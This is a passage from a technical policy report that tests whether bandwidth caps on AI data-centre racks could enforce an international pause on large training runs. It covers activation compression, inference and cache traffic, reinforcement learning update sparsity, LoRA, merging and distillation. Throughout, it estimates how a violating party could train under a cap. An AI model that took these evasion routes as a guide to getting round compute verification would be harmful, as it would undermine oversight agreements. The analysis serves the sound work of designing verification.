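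Activations are harder to compress than gradients. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that when many copies of a model compress their gradients, the errors are independent and partly cancel in the average. An error in the activations, however, passes through all the later layers and can grow on the way. In *Subspace Networks* (2025), Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues tried three standard methods on an eight-layer model: keeping only the largest numbers, rounding, and approximating the activations with smaller matrices. None of them could train the model at a compression of about 100 times, and rounding can shrink 16-bit numbers by at most a factor of 16.

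Ramasinghe and colleagues at Pluralis avoided the errors by changing the model. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total and passes the total to the next layer. The researchers restricted the layers so that together they could change this total in only 40 of 4,096 independent directions, so 40 numbers describe exactly what the layers have added. The sending stage transmits those numbers, and the receiving stage rebuilds the full total using a table of starting values that every stage stores. The gradients sent back shrink by the same factor, about 100.

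No information is lost in transmission, but a restricted model might learn less than an unrestricted one. Ramasinghe and colleagues trained a restricted model with 640 million parameters on 12 billion tokens. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 12.53 on one set of texts, compared with 12.61 for the ordinary model. The restriction may have done so little harm because the matrices that write to the running total tend to end up using few directions in ordinary training anyway. With compression, a model with 2 billion parameters trained at 592 tokens per second over 80 Mb/s links, almost as fast as the 603 tokens per second it reached without compression over 100 Gb/s links. Without compression, it trained at only 36 tokens per second over the 80 Mb/s links.

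They also ran a model with 8 billion parameters on 64 GPUs in four regions of the world, connected at 60 to 350 Mb/s. It trained as fast as the uncompressed model did in a single region. The uncompressed model was 13 times slower when spread over the four regions.

A second group confirmed that compression of this order is possible, using a different method. *ResBM* (Aboudib, Lopez Portillo et al., 2026) puts a small trainable network on each side of a boundary, one to compress the activations and the other to restore them. The group trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens. With 128-fold compression, its perplexity was 21.77, compared with 21.75 for the uncompressed model. However, the comparison favours the compressed model, because they trained it with Muon, a newer method of calculating updates, and the uncompressed one with the older AdamW. They also found that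 Muon speeds up the training of uncompressed models, so compression may harm performance more than the 0.02 difference in perplexity suggests.

The largest test so far is Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters that Avraham and colleagues trained on 500 billion tokens in May and June 2026. They divided it into seven stages. Over the 40 days, 330 machines from outside contributors helped run the middle five, mostly with consumer GPUs and connections of at least 200 Mb/s. A text of 4,096 tokens produces 671 Mb of activations at each boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 Mb/s. Compressed 100-fold, they take about 0.03 seconds (own calculation).

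Pluralis-8B also combined a compressed pipeline with low-communication training. Machines that held the same stage averaged only 5% of their parameters every 20 steps and kept computing during the averaging. The run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place, and its final loss was close to that of a conventional run. However, Pluralis kept the first and last stages on its own machines, which had fast connections, and only those machines calculated the averages. The main limits on speed were network delay and the type of GPU, and delay would hardly matter between racks in one building.

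*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), another paper on the Pluralis approach, calls pipeline training over slow links "now well established". That is fair for dense models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The model in Lucid Computing's example is 7,000 times larger, and the reference run takes about 32,000 times as much computation as Pluralis-8B (own calculations). The example also uses a mixture-of-experts model, whereas all the experiments with 100-fold compression described here used dense models.

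Some evidence suggests that compression gets easier as models get larger. Pluralis needed 40 numbers per token for a model with a width of 2,048 and about 51 for one with a width of 5,120, so the data grew much more slowly than the width. Avraham and colleagues don't claim a general law from two models. Percentages and ratios from different projects can't always be compared directly, because they don't all use the same baseline. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), which gives preliminary results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, measures its compression against 32-bit activations, so its ratios are twice what they would be against the 16-bit activations in Lucid Computing's formula.

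### What 100-fold compression would do to the slowdown

The table applies Lucid Computing's formula to a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack. We calculated the last row, and the others are Lucid Computing's figures or follow directly from them. All the figures leave out the exchange of gradients between copies.

| Compression of activations | Cap alone, 36 racks per copy | Cap alone, 16 racks | With random routing, 36 racks | With random routing, 16 racks |
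|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 220 | 94 | 7,800 | 1,500 |
| 4-fold | 55 | 24 | 2,000 | 370 |
| 100-fold | 2.2 | 1 (no slowdown) | 78 | 15 |

With 100-fold compression, the pipeline needs so little bandwidth that gradient traffic becomes significant again. In the previous section, a sparse model of this kind needed 25 GB/s per copy with 4-bit numbers and an exchange every 100 steps, which is 0.7 GB/s for each of a copy's 36 racks. Without random routing, the gradients and compressed activations together would slow the run by a factor of about 8 under a 1 Gb/s cap. With an exchange every 500 steps, the factor would be about 3, and the 440 racks would finish in ten months (own calculations). They would hold only 12 copies of the model, which is within the range covered by experiments with low-communication training.

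Without random routing, slowing this run by a factor of 100 would require a cap of about 80 Mb/s per rack with 100 local steps, or 33 Mb/s with 500. The 33 Mb/s cap is close to the 27 Mb/s calculated earlier for a dense model that fits in one rack. If compression works this well on very large models, having to split a model across pods gives the verifier hardly any extra protection.

Effective random routing would still help a lot, partly because it also slows the exchange of gradients. The averaged gradients for one stage are useful only to the pods that hold that stage, so they too would take many attempts to arrive. With 16 racks per copy, the run would be about 210 times slower with 100 local steps and 55 times slower with 500 (own calculations). Lucid Computing's floor of 350 is therefore too high if a violator can match, at 60 trillion parameters, the compression that Pluralis has shown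 at 8 billion. Nobody has tested whether this is possible, and an agreement meant to last several years shouldn't rely on it being impossible.

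## What inference needs, and what a cap would cost it

Some of the training methods described above would slow down only a little under a cap of 1 Gb/s per rack, so a cautious verifier will want a lower cap. How much lower it can go depends on how much traffic a rack must exchange with the outside to serve a model.

### A rack serving text at full speed

For text, the traffic is the number of tokens that the rack reads or writes per second, multiplied by the bytes per token. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, about the highest speed they found reported for DeepSeek-R1, and two bytes per token. For 72 GPUs, that gives

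72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB/s.

Lucid Computing starts from the rack's computing speed. Reading a token takes two operations per active parameter, and the 6-trillion-parameter model in its example uses 400 billion parameters per token. Lucid assumes that the rack reaches half its peak speed, or 3.6e17 operations per second:

3.6e17 / (2 × 4e11) = 450,000 tokens per second.

At four bytes per token, the average for ordinary text, this is 1.8 MB/s. Lucid then triples the figure to cover encryption, message formatting and repeated transmissions, which brings it to 5 to 6 MB/s.

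The two estimates nearly agree before the tripling, because Lucid's estimate assumes fewer tokens read per rack but allows more bytes for each. An operator short of bandwidth could avoid much of the overhead by sending compact token numbers in large bundles, so the lower estimate is closer to what a rack needs. The higher one is closer to what a rack would use with unchanged software. The assumed speeds are also realistic. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second for each server of eight H100s, or about 6,500 and 2,800 per GPU.

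The 85 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart calculated in 2024 is now far too low for inference. They used Llama 3.1 405B, which processed only about 310 input tokens per second per GPU. Faster chips and sparse models have since raised that rate about thirtyfold. Under their cap of 1 Mb/s, a rack could take in about 59,000 tokens per second, a twelfth of the rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume. The 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose for their own four-GPU cluster would let a full rack run at about 70% of the rate they assume (own calculations).

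Compression could help, but probably less than Scher and Thiergart hope. They think text could shrink to less than one bit per token. Repeated text compresses much more easily, but for new text this would require a compressor that predicts tokens with a perplexity below 2. The models in the compression experiments above had perplexities of 12 or more (own calculation). Larger models predict better, but running one to compress the traffic would take a lot of compute.

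Writing answers produces less traffic than reading prompts. The chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each new token in a conversation, which they can do about 90 times per second in Lucid's example. With a thousand or more conversations in progress, the rack generates about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1 to 2 MB/s with overhead. Services that return embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) may send 10 MB/s.

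Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. Separate limits would also make training harder, because a violator can compress the data its pods send more than the data they receive. In the Covenant run, outgoing updates used one-eighteenth as many bits per parameter as a 4-bit exchange. With an incoming limit of 125 MB/s per rack, an outgoing limit of 7 MB/s would cancel that advantage and still leave room for text and most uses of embeddings (own calculation).

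### Where the 1 Gb/s comes from

Images use more bandwidth than text for the same amount of computation. Lucid estimates that a model reads 50 to 150 bytes of image data per token, so a rack that reads mostly images needs 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid doubles the 60 MB/s and rounds up to 125 MB/s, or 1 Gb/s, in each direction, averaged over 60 seconds.

Image input therefore determines the proposed cap. With the same twofold margin, a cap for text alone would be about 12 MB/s, or 100 Mb/s (own calculation). An agreement could apply that lower cap to most racks and send image-heavy requests to a smaller group with a higher cap. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar division, with many pods restricted to text and extra oversight for those that handle larger files.

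Image generation would be a problem mainly under the strictest caps. When the Sarbakysh and Moskvin prototype produced one image every two seconds, its traffic peaked at 700 KB/s, which suggests about 1.4 MB per image. A rack capped at 1 MB/s could deliver less than one such image per second, while one capped at 1 Gb/s could deliver about 90 (own calculation).

Lucid's calculation also assumes a very large model. A smaller model needs less computation per token, so the same rack can read more text. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that uses only 8 billion parameters per token while reading. By Lucid's formula, a rack running it could read 22.5 million tokens per second, which would require 270 MB/s with overhead. Real systems are slower, and LMSYS measured about half the speed the formula gives for an H100. At half speed, the rack would still need 135 MB/s, slightly more than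 the cap. Sending two bytes per token without the overhead would reduce the traffic to about 22 MB/s at the same speed (own calculations). Operators of small models would therefore have to send their text more compactly or leave some chips idle.

### What has to stay inside the pod

These estimates count only prompts and answers. The chips that serve a large model must also send each other a lot of data, including the exchanges between experts described earlier. Many operators, like DeepSeek, use separate groups of chips to read prompts (prefill) and write answers (decode), which requires sending a lot of data between the groups. Reading is limited mainly by how fast the chips calculate, and writing by how fast they fetch data from memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that separating the two and spreading experts across many chips can considerably improve performance per dollar.

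After the first group processes a prompt, it sends the intermediate results (the KV cache) to the second group, which would otherwise have to process the prompt again. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, reports how fast a server with eight H200 GPUs produces this data from 32,000-token prompts. The rate was 60 Gb/s with MiniMax-M2.5, which stores results for every token in every layer. It was only 3.2 Gb/s with Moonshot's own trillion-parameter model, because three quarters of that model's attention layers keep a fixed-size summary instead.

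A rack of 72 such GPUs would send about 540 Gb/s with the first model and 29 Gb/s with the second (own calculation). Neither fits under a 1 Gb/s cap. Exempting cache transfers would defeat the purpose of the cap, because DiLoCo with 100 local steps needs only 14 Gb/s per rack in the reference run, so a violator could train at full speed within a 29 Gb/s allowance.

Reading and writing therefore have to share a pod, so operators can't put them on different types of chip in different buildings. The Moonshot researchers used measurements of such a system's parts to estimate that 32 H200s reading the long prompts and 64 cheaper H20s doing everything else would handle 54% more requests than 96 H20s. For the same money, the estimated gain was about 15%, which is a better measure of what a cap would cost the operator.

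Keeping both groups in one rack is no longer difficult. The LMSYS system used 96 H100s to serve DeepSeek's model in 2025. vLLM (2026), the team behind a widely used serving program, published results for newer models and chips in September. The configurations that processed the most tokens per GPU, while keeping answers above 50 tokens per second for at least nine users in ten, used 12 GB300 GPUs for DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and 16 for Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion). A 72-GPU rack could hold four of the Kimi K3 configurations. For models of this size, pods could be smaller than a rack, which would also reduce the size of the model that each pod can train alone.

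### Agents and cached conversations

Under the full Lucid design, agents are harder to serve than chatbots. An agent works in many short turns, and in each one it calls a tool such as a search engine, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. In the coding sessions vLLM describes, the median session had 43 turns, and the median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. More than 96% of the input was text the model had already read. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 157 turns in DeepSeek's coding tasks, with only 429 new tokens per turn in conversations averaging 32,700 tokens.

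Operators save the KV cache between turns so that the model has to read only the new text. Random routing prevents most of this reuse, because the next turn usually goes to a pod that doesn't have the cache. Lucid accounts for this in its bandwidth estimate, noting that a resent conversation is just more text to read and that the rack's computing speed limits how much it can read. But rereading the text also takes up the chips' time. At Lucid's own speeds, a typical turn from the vLLM data would occupy the rack for 0.32 seconds instead of 0.017, about 19 times as long (own calculation).

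Some turns would reach a pod that had handled an earlier turn and still had part of the conversation cached. With 100 pods and 43 turns, this would save only about an eighth of the reading, even if every pod kept every cache (own calculation). Keeping each session on one randomly chosen pod would solve the problem for agents, but a violator could then open new sessions until one was assigned to the pod it wanted.

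Storing the caches on a shared server outside the pods doesn't work either, although caches have become much smaller. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model and about 80 times less than DeepSeek-V3. At 1 Gb/s, the cache for 142,000 tokens would still take a second to load, while the rack could reprocess the text in roughly a hundredth of that time (own calculations).

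With a cap but no random routing, pods can keep their own caches, which makes agents affordable again. vLLM processed 83,000 tokens per GPU per second with DeepSeek V4 Pro, including cached tokens. At that speed, a rack would receive 24 MB/s if users sent the whole conversation again every turn, or 72 MB/s with Lucid's allowance for overhead. At vLLM's highest speed, 130,000 tokens per GPU per second, the rack would need 112 MB/s with the same allowance, just under the cap. If the pod also stored the text, so that users sent only what was new, 1 to 3 MB/s would be enough at the lower speed (own calculations), and an operator could accept a much lower cap.

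The caches also need space inside the pod. Wu and colleagues found that long agent sessions exceed the available memory, so DeepSeek keeps their caches on disks outside the servers. Each server reads them over a link of up to 400 Gb/s, which is the bottleneck. Lucid's pod has only 4 TB of fast storage, enough to hold the caches of about 1,700 average-length conversations for DeepSeek-V3, or 137,000 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (own calculation). The storage limit would have been a serious problem for agent services two years ago, but it matters much less for models with caches as small as V4.1-Flash's.

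### Loading a model

Under a cap that leaves ample bandwidth for text, sending a model can take days or months. The table gives sending times at the three proposed limits. The context is the 142,000-token request above, at four bytes per token. We calculated all the times except the 75 days, which is Scher and Thiergart's figure.

| What enters the pod | Size | 1 Gb/s | 1 MB/s | 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
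| Text of a long context | 0.57 MB | 5 milliseconds | 0.6 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Its cache, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 126 MB | 1 second | 2 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Its cache, DeepSeek-V3 | 9.9 GB | 80 seconds | 2.8 hours | 22 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | 1.8 hours | 9 days | 75 days |
| Model with 6 trillion parameters | 6 TB | 13 hours | 69 days | 1.5 years |

At 1 Gb/s, an operator could tolerate the 13-hour transfer. Serving text uses only about 5% of the cap, so the new model can arrive while the old one keeps running. The rack can hold the new model in its CPU memory, which adds 17 TB to the GPU memory in Lucid's example. A power failure would be worse, because the 6 TB model doesn't fit in the 4 TB of fast storage. Unless the agreement allowed more storage, the rack would be out of service for 13 hours after the power returned (own calculation).

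Lower caps need a separate way to load models. Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally turning the physical switch to its fast position, for example once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, a 6 TB model loads in two minutes. The pods could also use that time to exchange results for a forbidden training run. But the reference run completes about 58,000 steps in 48 hours, and the low-communication experiments above went no further than 500 steps between exchanges (own calculations). Exchanges that rare are unlikely to work, provided that the switch returns to its slow position after a few minutes. If it stayed in the fast position for hours, low-communication training could run at full speed during that time.

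Sarbakysh and Moskvin also mention limits on the total volume over a longer period, with exceptions for infrequent bursts. The length of the period matters a great deal. One 6 TB load every 48 hours averages 35 MB/s, far above a cap of 1 MB/s, while one a month averages 2.3 MB/s (own calculation).

Their most promising suggestion is to send models through a server that the verifier trusts. The operator copies the model to this server, which sends it to the pods only after confirming that the agreement allows it. Data on this route moves only into the pods, so they can't use the route to send gradients.

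Even so, one-way loading could help a violator if it were available at any time. In DiLoCo, every pod receives the same updated model at the end of a round, and a loading server could deliver it. The pods would then need the capped link only to send their own updates. With the compression from the Covenant run, an update for a dense model with a trillion parameters is about 27 GB, which takes 220 seconds to send at 1 Gb/s. The reference run completes about 74 steps in that time, so DiLoCo with 100 local steps per round would lose no time (own calculation). The server must therefore limit how often models enter the pods, in addition to checking which models enter. Developers who can now change their models at any time would have to plan releases around that limit.

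### What changes for the operator

Lucid proposes that each pod only answer requests, and calls this the most burdensome part of its design for developers. A model could still use web search or run programs, but software outside the pod would have to do the work and return the result through the router. This would add little traffic, and the operator would mainly have to move the tools to other machines and rebuild the software that connects them to the model.

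Lucid expects modest changes for companies that mostly generate text, classify documents or compute embeddings, though it has made only an initial analysis. It expects much more disruption for teams that debug programs on the chips, install software as they need it, read directly from large databases or keep a user's session on one machine.

Random routing may also slow the service when demand is high, since the router can send a request to a pod that is already busy. Lucid suggests that a busy pod could signal the router to stop sending it new requests for, say, ten seconds. But only a few pods could do this at once, because otherwise a violator could use the pauses to steer its messages to chosen pods.

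The cap also ties the operator to the model size for which the verifier approved the pods. If the agreement later allowed a model too large for one rack, two racks could share it only by passing activations over the capped link. With the model width of 16,384 from Lucid's example and no compression, a 1 Gb/s link could carry activations for about 3,800 tokens per second (own calculation), less than a hundredth of the rate at which one rack now processes input. To avoid this bottleneck, the parties would have to agree on larger pods and then rebuild the network.

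### Research and scientific computing

A cap could do the most harm to workloads that need many racks at once. Scientific simulations often divide a region among machines, which then exchange the values along their shared borders at every time step. Suppose each rack simulates the weather for a block of 1,000 by 1,000 grid columns, with 100 levels and ten four-byte values per point. Its four sides contain 16 MB of data, which takes 0.13 seconds to send at 1 Gb/s and 16 seconds at 1 MB/s (own calculation). The chips would probably finish the arithmetic for each step much sooner and then wait for the data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name weather simulation as a use they didn't test, so its real traffic under a cap is unknown.

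A cap would disrupt AI research less if each experiment fitted in one rack, but the training text would still have to be loaded into the rack. A trillion tokens is about 4 TB, which takes nine hours to load at 1 Gb/s and 46 days at 1 MB/s (own calculation). Researchers also constantly change their programs and inspect intermediate results, which Lucid's rules for pods would make difficult. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that experiments make up a significant share of chip use, so this could be a large burden for an AI company.

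An agreement could leave a small, declared group of racks uncapped for research and simulation. Ten of the reference run's racks, working together, would need about 11 years to complete the run (own calculation). The verifier would still have to monitor what runs on them, because ten racks can train a smaller model in a few months.

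## Training that a cap does not stop

A cap on a rack's outside link does not affect training that stays inside the rack. It also barely slows some kinds of training that use many racks but exchange very little data between them. How much this matters depends on how close such training can come to the result of one large run.

### What one pod can train

A 72-GPU rack running at the speed assumed for the reference run, 2.88e17 operations per second, performs about 9e24 operations in a year (own calculation). That is just under 1e25, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of ways to control AI chips). The table gives the time one rack would need to repeat some well-known training runs (own calculations from published parameter and token counts).

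| Training run | Operations | Time on one rack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1e23 | 13 days |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8e23 | 19 days |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.4e23 | 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3e24 | 4.4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.2 years |
| Reference run | 1e27 | 110 years |

Lucid Computing may have assumed too high a speed. It used 40% of a peak figure that seems to include sparsity, a feature that skips zeros and isn't used in ordinary training. Without sparsity, the rack might run at half the assumed speed, or 4.5e24 operations a year, and training DeepSeek-V3 would take nine months.

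Either way, a rack needs a century or more for the reference run. That is slow enough for an agreement that only has to stop models larger than today's largest. But a cap around each rack won't help parties who want to prevent another DeepSeek-V3. The cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs, so 440 racks working separately could finish about 1,200 DeepSeek-V3-sized runs in a year (own calculation).

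A rack will also achieve more as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect this progress to make any fixed limit on computation outdated, and suggest that a panel of experts revise such limits regularly. The same applies to a limit on pod size.

Most training inside a pod is work that the parties to an agreement would want to permit anyway. Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, is usually short. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on 10 billion new tokens would take about two hours on one rack. Academic experiments are often smaller. Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens, roughly the upper end of the experiments on critical batch size described earlier, would take ten minutes on the same rack (own calculations).

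Lucid Computing's claims do not cover models that fit in one pod, or fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within a pod. It leaves these to a later phase, in which the verifier would record a pod's traffic and recompute some of the pod's answers.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from an already trained model. The model writes several answers to each of many problems, and a program scores them, for example by checking a mathematical result or running the code. A training system then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next set of answers.

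Writing the answers is ordinary inference, and it accounts for most of the work. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it takes over 70% of the running time when a model learns to use tools over many turns. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained with the help of volunteers' machines around the world, and reports that writing answers took 4 to 4.5 times as much computation as learning from them.

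The racks that write answers don't have to exchange gradients. They receive updated parameters and send back text. In each round of the INTELLECT-2 run, the machines wrote 4,096 answers. Even if every answer had 10,000 tokens, the answers would total only 82 MB at two bytes per token (own calculation). This outgoing traffic looks the same as that of a rack serving customers.

The updated parameters are much larger. Jiang and colleagues report that sending a complete trillion-parameter model between two Amazon data-centre regions takes 87.5 minutes, or about 3 Gb/s (own calculation). Over a 1 Gb/s link it would take 4.4 hours. In the INTELLECT-2 run, sending 62 GB of parameters to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. The machines kept writing answers with slightly outdated parameters during the transfer, so it added almost no time.

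#### Why the updates compress so well

In 2026, several groups found that they could leave out almost all of each update without losing anything. The training system keeps a precise 32-bit copy of every parameter, but the racks that generate answers use a copy rounded to 16 bits. In the usual 16-bit format, a parameter changes only if the update to it is larger than roughly 1/256 of its value. Reinforcement learning updates are so small that most don't immediately change the rounded value. They accumulate in the 32-bit copy until, many steps later, they are large enough to change it.

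In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that each step changed more than 99% of the precise numbers in a model with 30 billion parameters, but only 0.6 to 0.7% of the rounded ones, in all five kinds of reinforcement learning they tried. In models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, at most about 2% of the rounded numbers changed. Jiang and colleagues found 0.6 to 1.2% in six other models during the first five steps. The highest figure is 2.6%, which Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured for one of Meta's smaller models in *AuroraRL*.

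The sender therefore transmits only the numbers that changed and their positions, and the receiver ends up with exactly the same model. Hu and colleagues shrank updates by a factor of 60 to 101 this way. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), Miahi and Belilovsky used the method over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models and cut the average update from 14 GB to 108 MB. Pretraining doesn't offer the same saving, because its updates are about a hundred times larger.

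The effect has been independently confirmed four times and has a simple explanation, so a verifier should assume that it also holds for large models. The table applies Hu and colleagues' compression to a model with a trillion parameters. The last column assumes that each round of answers and learning takes 22 minutes, not counting the time spent sending data, which is about as long as in the INTELLECT-2 run. It also assumes that sending overlaps with computing (own calculations).

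| Cap per pod | Sending all parameters | Sending only the changes | Slowdown with changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 3 to 4 minutes | none |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.9 days | 27 to 44 minutes | 1.2 to 2 |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 6 to 9 hours | 15 to 25 |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 2 to 3 days | 120 to 200 |

A cap of 1 Gb/s doesn't slow this kind of training at all, and a cap that leaves room only for text slows it by a factor of two at most. The stricter caps slow it more, but the table may overstate by how much. Many companies serve models with 8-bit parameters, which change even less often. Hu and colleagues found that only 0.07% of them changed per step in one run. At three bytes per change, the update for a trillion parameters would be about 2 GB, and a cap of 1 MB/s would slow training by a factor of only about 1.5 (own calculation). But that measurement comes from a single model,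 and Jiang and colleagues point out that low-precision formats often give a group of parameters a shared scale factor, so a change in that factor can alter many stored numbers at once.

Longer rounds or letting the racks work with older parameters would also reduce the slowdown. The parameters can't be too old, though, because the model learns less reliably from answers that an outdated version wrote. INTELLECT-2 allowed a delay of two steps. Jaghouar and colleagues think a delay of four or five could reduce the waiting further, but they say this needs more study.

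Random routing does little here, because every pod that writes answers needs the same update.

#### How large such a run could become

Learning is harder to spread over capped racks than writing answers. If one rack does all the learning, the model has to fit in that rack's memory for training, which limits it to about 1.7 trillion parameters. The rack's speed also limits how many answers the run can use. At the INTELLECT-2 run's ratio of writing to learning computation, one training rack can use the answers written by the equivalent of four or five others, so the whole group performs about 5e25 operations a year, a twentieth of the reference run (own calculation). Jaghouar and colleagues expect writing to take a larger share of the computation in future, because models solve hard problems only occasionally and learn little from most attempts. If writing took 20 times as much computation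 as learning, the total would be 1.9e26 operations a year (own calculation).

Several racks could also share the learning. Miahi and Belilovsky tested a version of DiLoCo for reinforcement learning with four workers. The workers exchanged results after every four or eight local steps and held back changes too small to affect the rounded parameters. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each worker sent 1.77 GB per exchange, 17 times less than with plain DiLoCo, and the model did about as well on a set of mathematics problems. For a trillion parameters, each rack would have to send about 230 GB, which takes half an hour at 1 Gb/s. Receiving could take four times as long, because the workers change different parameters. If eight local steps took 22 minutes, the cap would slow the run by a factor of up to about 6 (own calculations). This extrapolates a long way from 7 billion parameters and four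 workers. Miahi and Belilovsky also used the longest intervals at which training stayed stable, so the hundreds of local steps used in pretraining may not work here.

Companies already do large-scale reinforcement learning across separate sites. Ruan and colleagues report that Cursor, which makes programming software, trained Composer 2, a 1.04-trillion-parameter model, in three GPU regions because no single region had enough capacity. They don't give the speed of the links between the regions. Ruan and colleagues' own system ran in up to four regions over links of 1 to 10 Gb/s. With models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, it came within 9% of the speed of an ideal single-site cluster.

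How much capability this adds to a finished model is less certain. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B and raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 76.6 to 78.8 and on a programming test from 66.1 to 67.8. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The changes were small, which Jaghouar and colleagues attribute to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. The run lasted only about two weeks, so it is weak evidence of what a government could achieve with hundreds of racks and several years.

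Sarbakysh and Moskvin left open whether reinforcement learning gets around interconnect limits and whether it then produces significant gains. The traffic measurements show that a cap of 1 Gb/s would not prevent reinforcement learning. The size of the gains matters more to an agreement, because if larger models were paused, improving existing ones would be the obvious way to make progress. To stop that too, the parties would need either a much lower cap or a check on which model each pod is running.

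### Training few parameters

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. It leaves the original parameters fixed and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one, whose product it adds to the original. If the large matrix has 16,384 rows and columns and the narrow ones have 16 columns or rows, LoRA trains

2 × 16 × 16,384 / 16,384² = 1/512

as many numbers. The gradients shrink by the same factor. Each step also takes about a third less computation, because the chips don't have to calculate gradients for the fixed parameters.

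On the cluster of the reference run, exchanging these gradients at every step would take about 2 GB/s per rack instead of 670 GB/s. A cap of 1 Gb/s would still slow the exchange by a factor of 16. With an exchange every 100 steps, each rack would need 20 MB/s, and the cap would have no effect (own calculations). It is unclear whether LoRA tolerates such infrequent exchanges, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin left their analysis of LoRA for future work.

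LoRA's small memory requirement matters more for a cap than its small traffic. A rack that can serve a model with 6 trillion parameters has far too little memory to train all of them, but it could adapt the model with LoRA without any traffic between racks, since the fixed parameters take up no more space than they do for serving. Limiting a pod's memory therefore restricts full training much more than adaptation.

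LoRA is much less convincing as a substitute for a large pretraining run. The narrow matrices can change each layer in only 16 of its 16,384 directions. That is often enough to teach a finished model a style or a specialised task, but a new model has to learn everything. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list pretraining with LoRA among the methods to test before relying on a cap.

### Merging and distillation

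Racks can also train separate models and combine them only at the end, which no cap that permits inference can prevent. The simplest method averages the parameters of models that started from the same original. Sending a trillion 16-bit parameters once a year averages 63 KB/s, about half of what even the 1 Mb/s cap allows (own calculation).

The obstacle to merging models only once, at the end of training, is the quality of the result. This is like DiLoCo with a single exchange, so the models have far more time to drift apart than in any of the experiments described earlier. Merging may still be useful after fine-tuning, when the models differ less. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest training models on separate kinds of reasoning and merging them, either at the end or repeatedly, but they call it an open question whether this works.

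Specialised models could instead stay separate, each answering the questions it handles best. Lucid Computing mentions systems built from many pod-sized models as a risk to watch, but says no published method of this kind matches the quality of one large pretraining run. It bases that claim on a single survey, in an appendix that an AI tool wrote, so the claim is weak evidence that the gap will last.

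Distillation transfers abilities through text. A teacher model writes answers, and a student model learns to produce similar ones. A rack that writes 100,000 tokens per second produces about 3 trillion in a year, and sending them takes only 200 KB/s. Five racks could write more text in a year than DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3 (own calculations). The student can then train inside its own rack, so neither step needs more bandwidth than inference does.

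Distillation can make a small model much better than it would otherwise be. But it needs a strong teacher model, and a student trained to copy the teacher's answers is unlikely to surpass it. Under a pause, distillation would spread the abilities of the best existing models to smaller ones without producing one better than the best. A violator could add reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to do things its teacher couldn't, but the limits described above would then apply.

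Ansari reports that Pistillo and Villalobos found much the same gaps in laws that set a threshold for training computation. Developers can stay below such a threshold by fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a larger one, using more computation on each answer, or enlarging a model after its initial training. A cap with a memory limit makes the last option harder, because the enlarged model still has to fit in the pods that train it.

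### Training for longer

A violator can also accept the slowdown and wait. Under a cap that slows training by a factor of 100, the 440 racks of the reference run would together perform about 4e25 operations a year. That is too slow for the reference run, which would take almost 25 years, but fast enough to complete a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a frontier model in 2024, in 11 months (own calculations).

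Buying more racks does little to speed up training, because the added racks mostly sit idle during transfers. At 1 Gb/s and with 100 local steps, the dense reference run would take 3.3 years with either 440 or 880 racks, unless the violator also used larger batches or exchanged results less often (own calculation). More racks help more in reinforcement learning, because they can generate more answers without sending each other data.

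Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't consider longer training a major concern, because they expect a reasonable limit to slow training by roughly 100 times. But a cap of 1 Gb/s slows the reference run by much less than that if the violator uses low-communication training.

### Are bandwidth caps obsolete?

In their plan for a "Compute Pause Button", Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that Google DeepMind's hundredfold cut in bandwidth use undermines the core premise of limiting interconnect. They also warn that a violator could split a run into small tasks that each obey the limit. They find the long-term value of caps "increasingly questionable".

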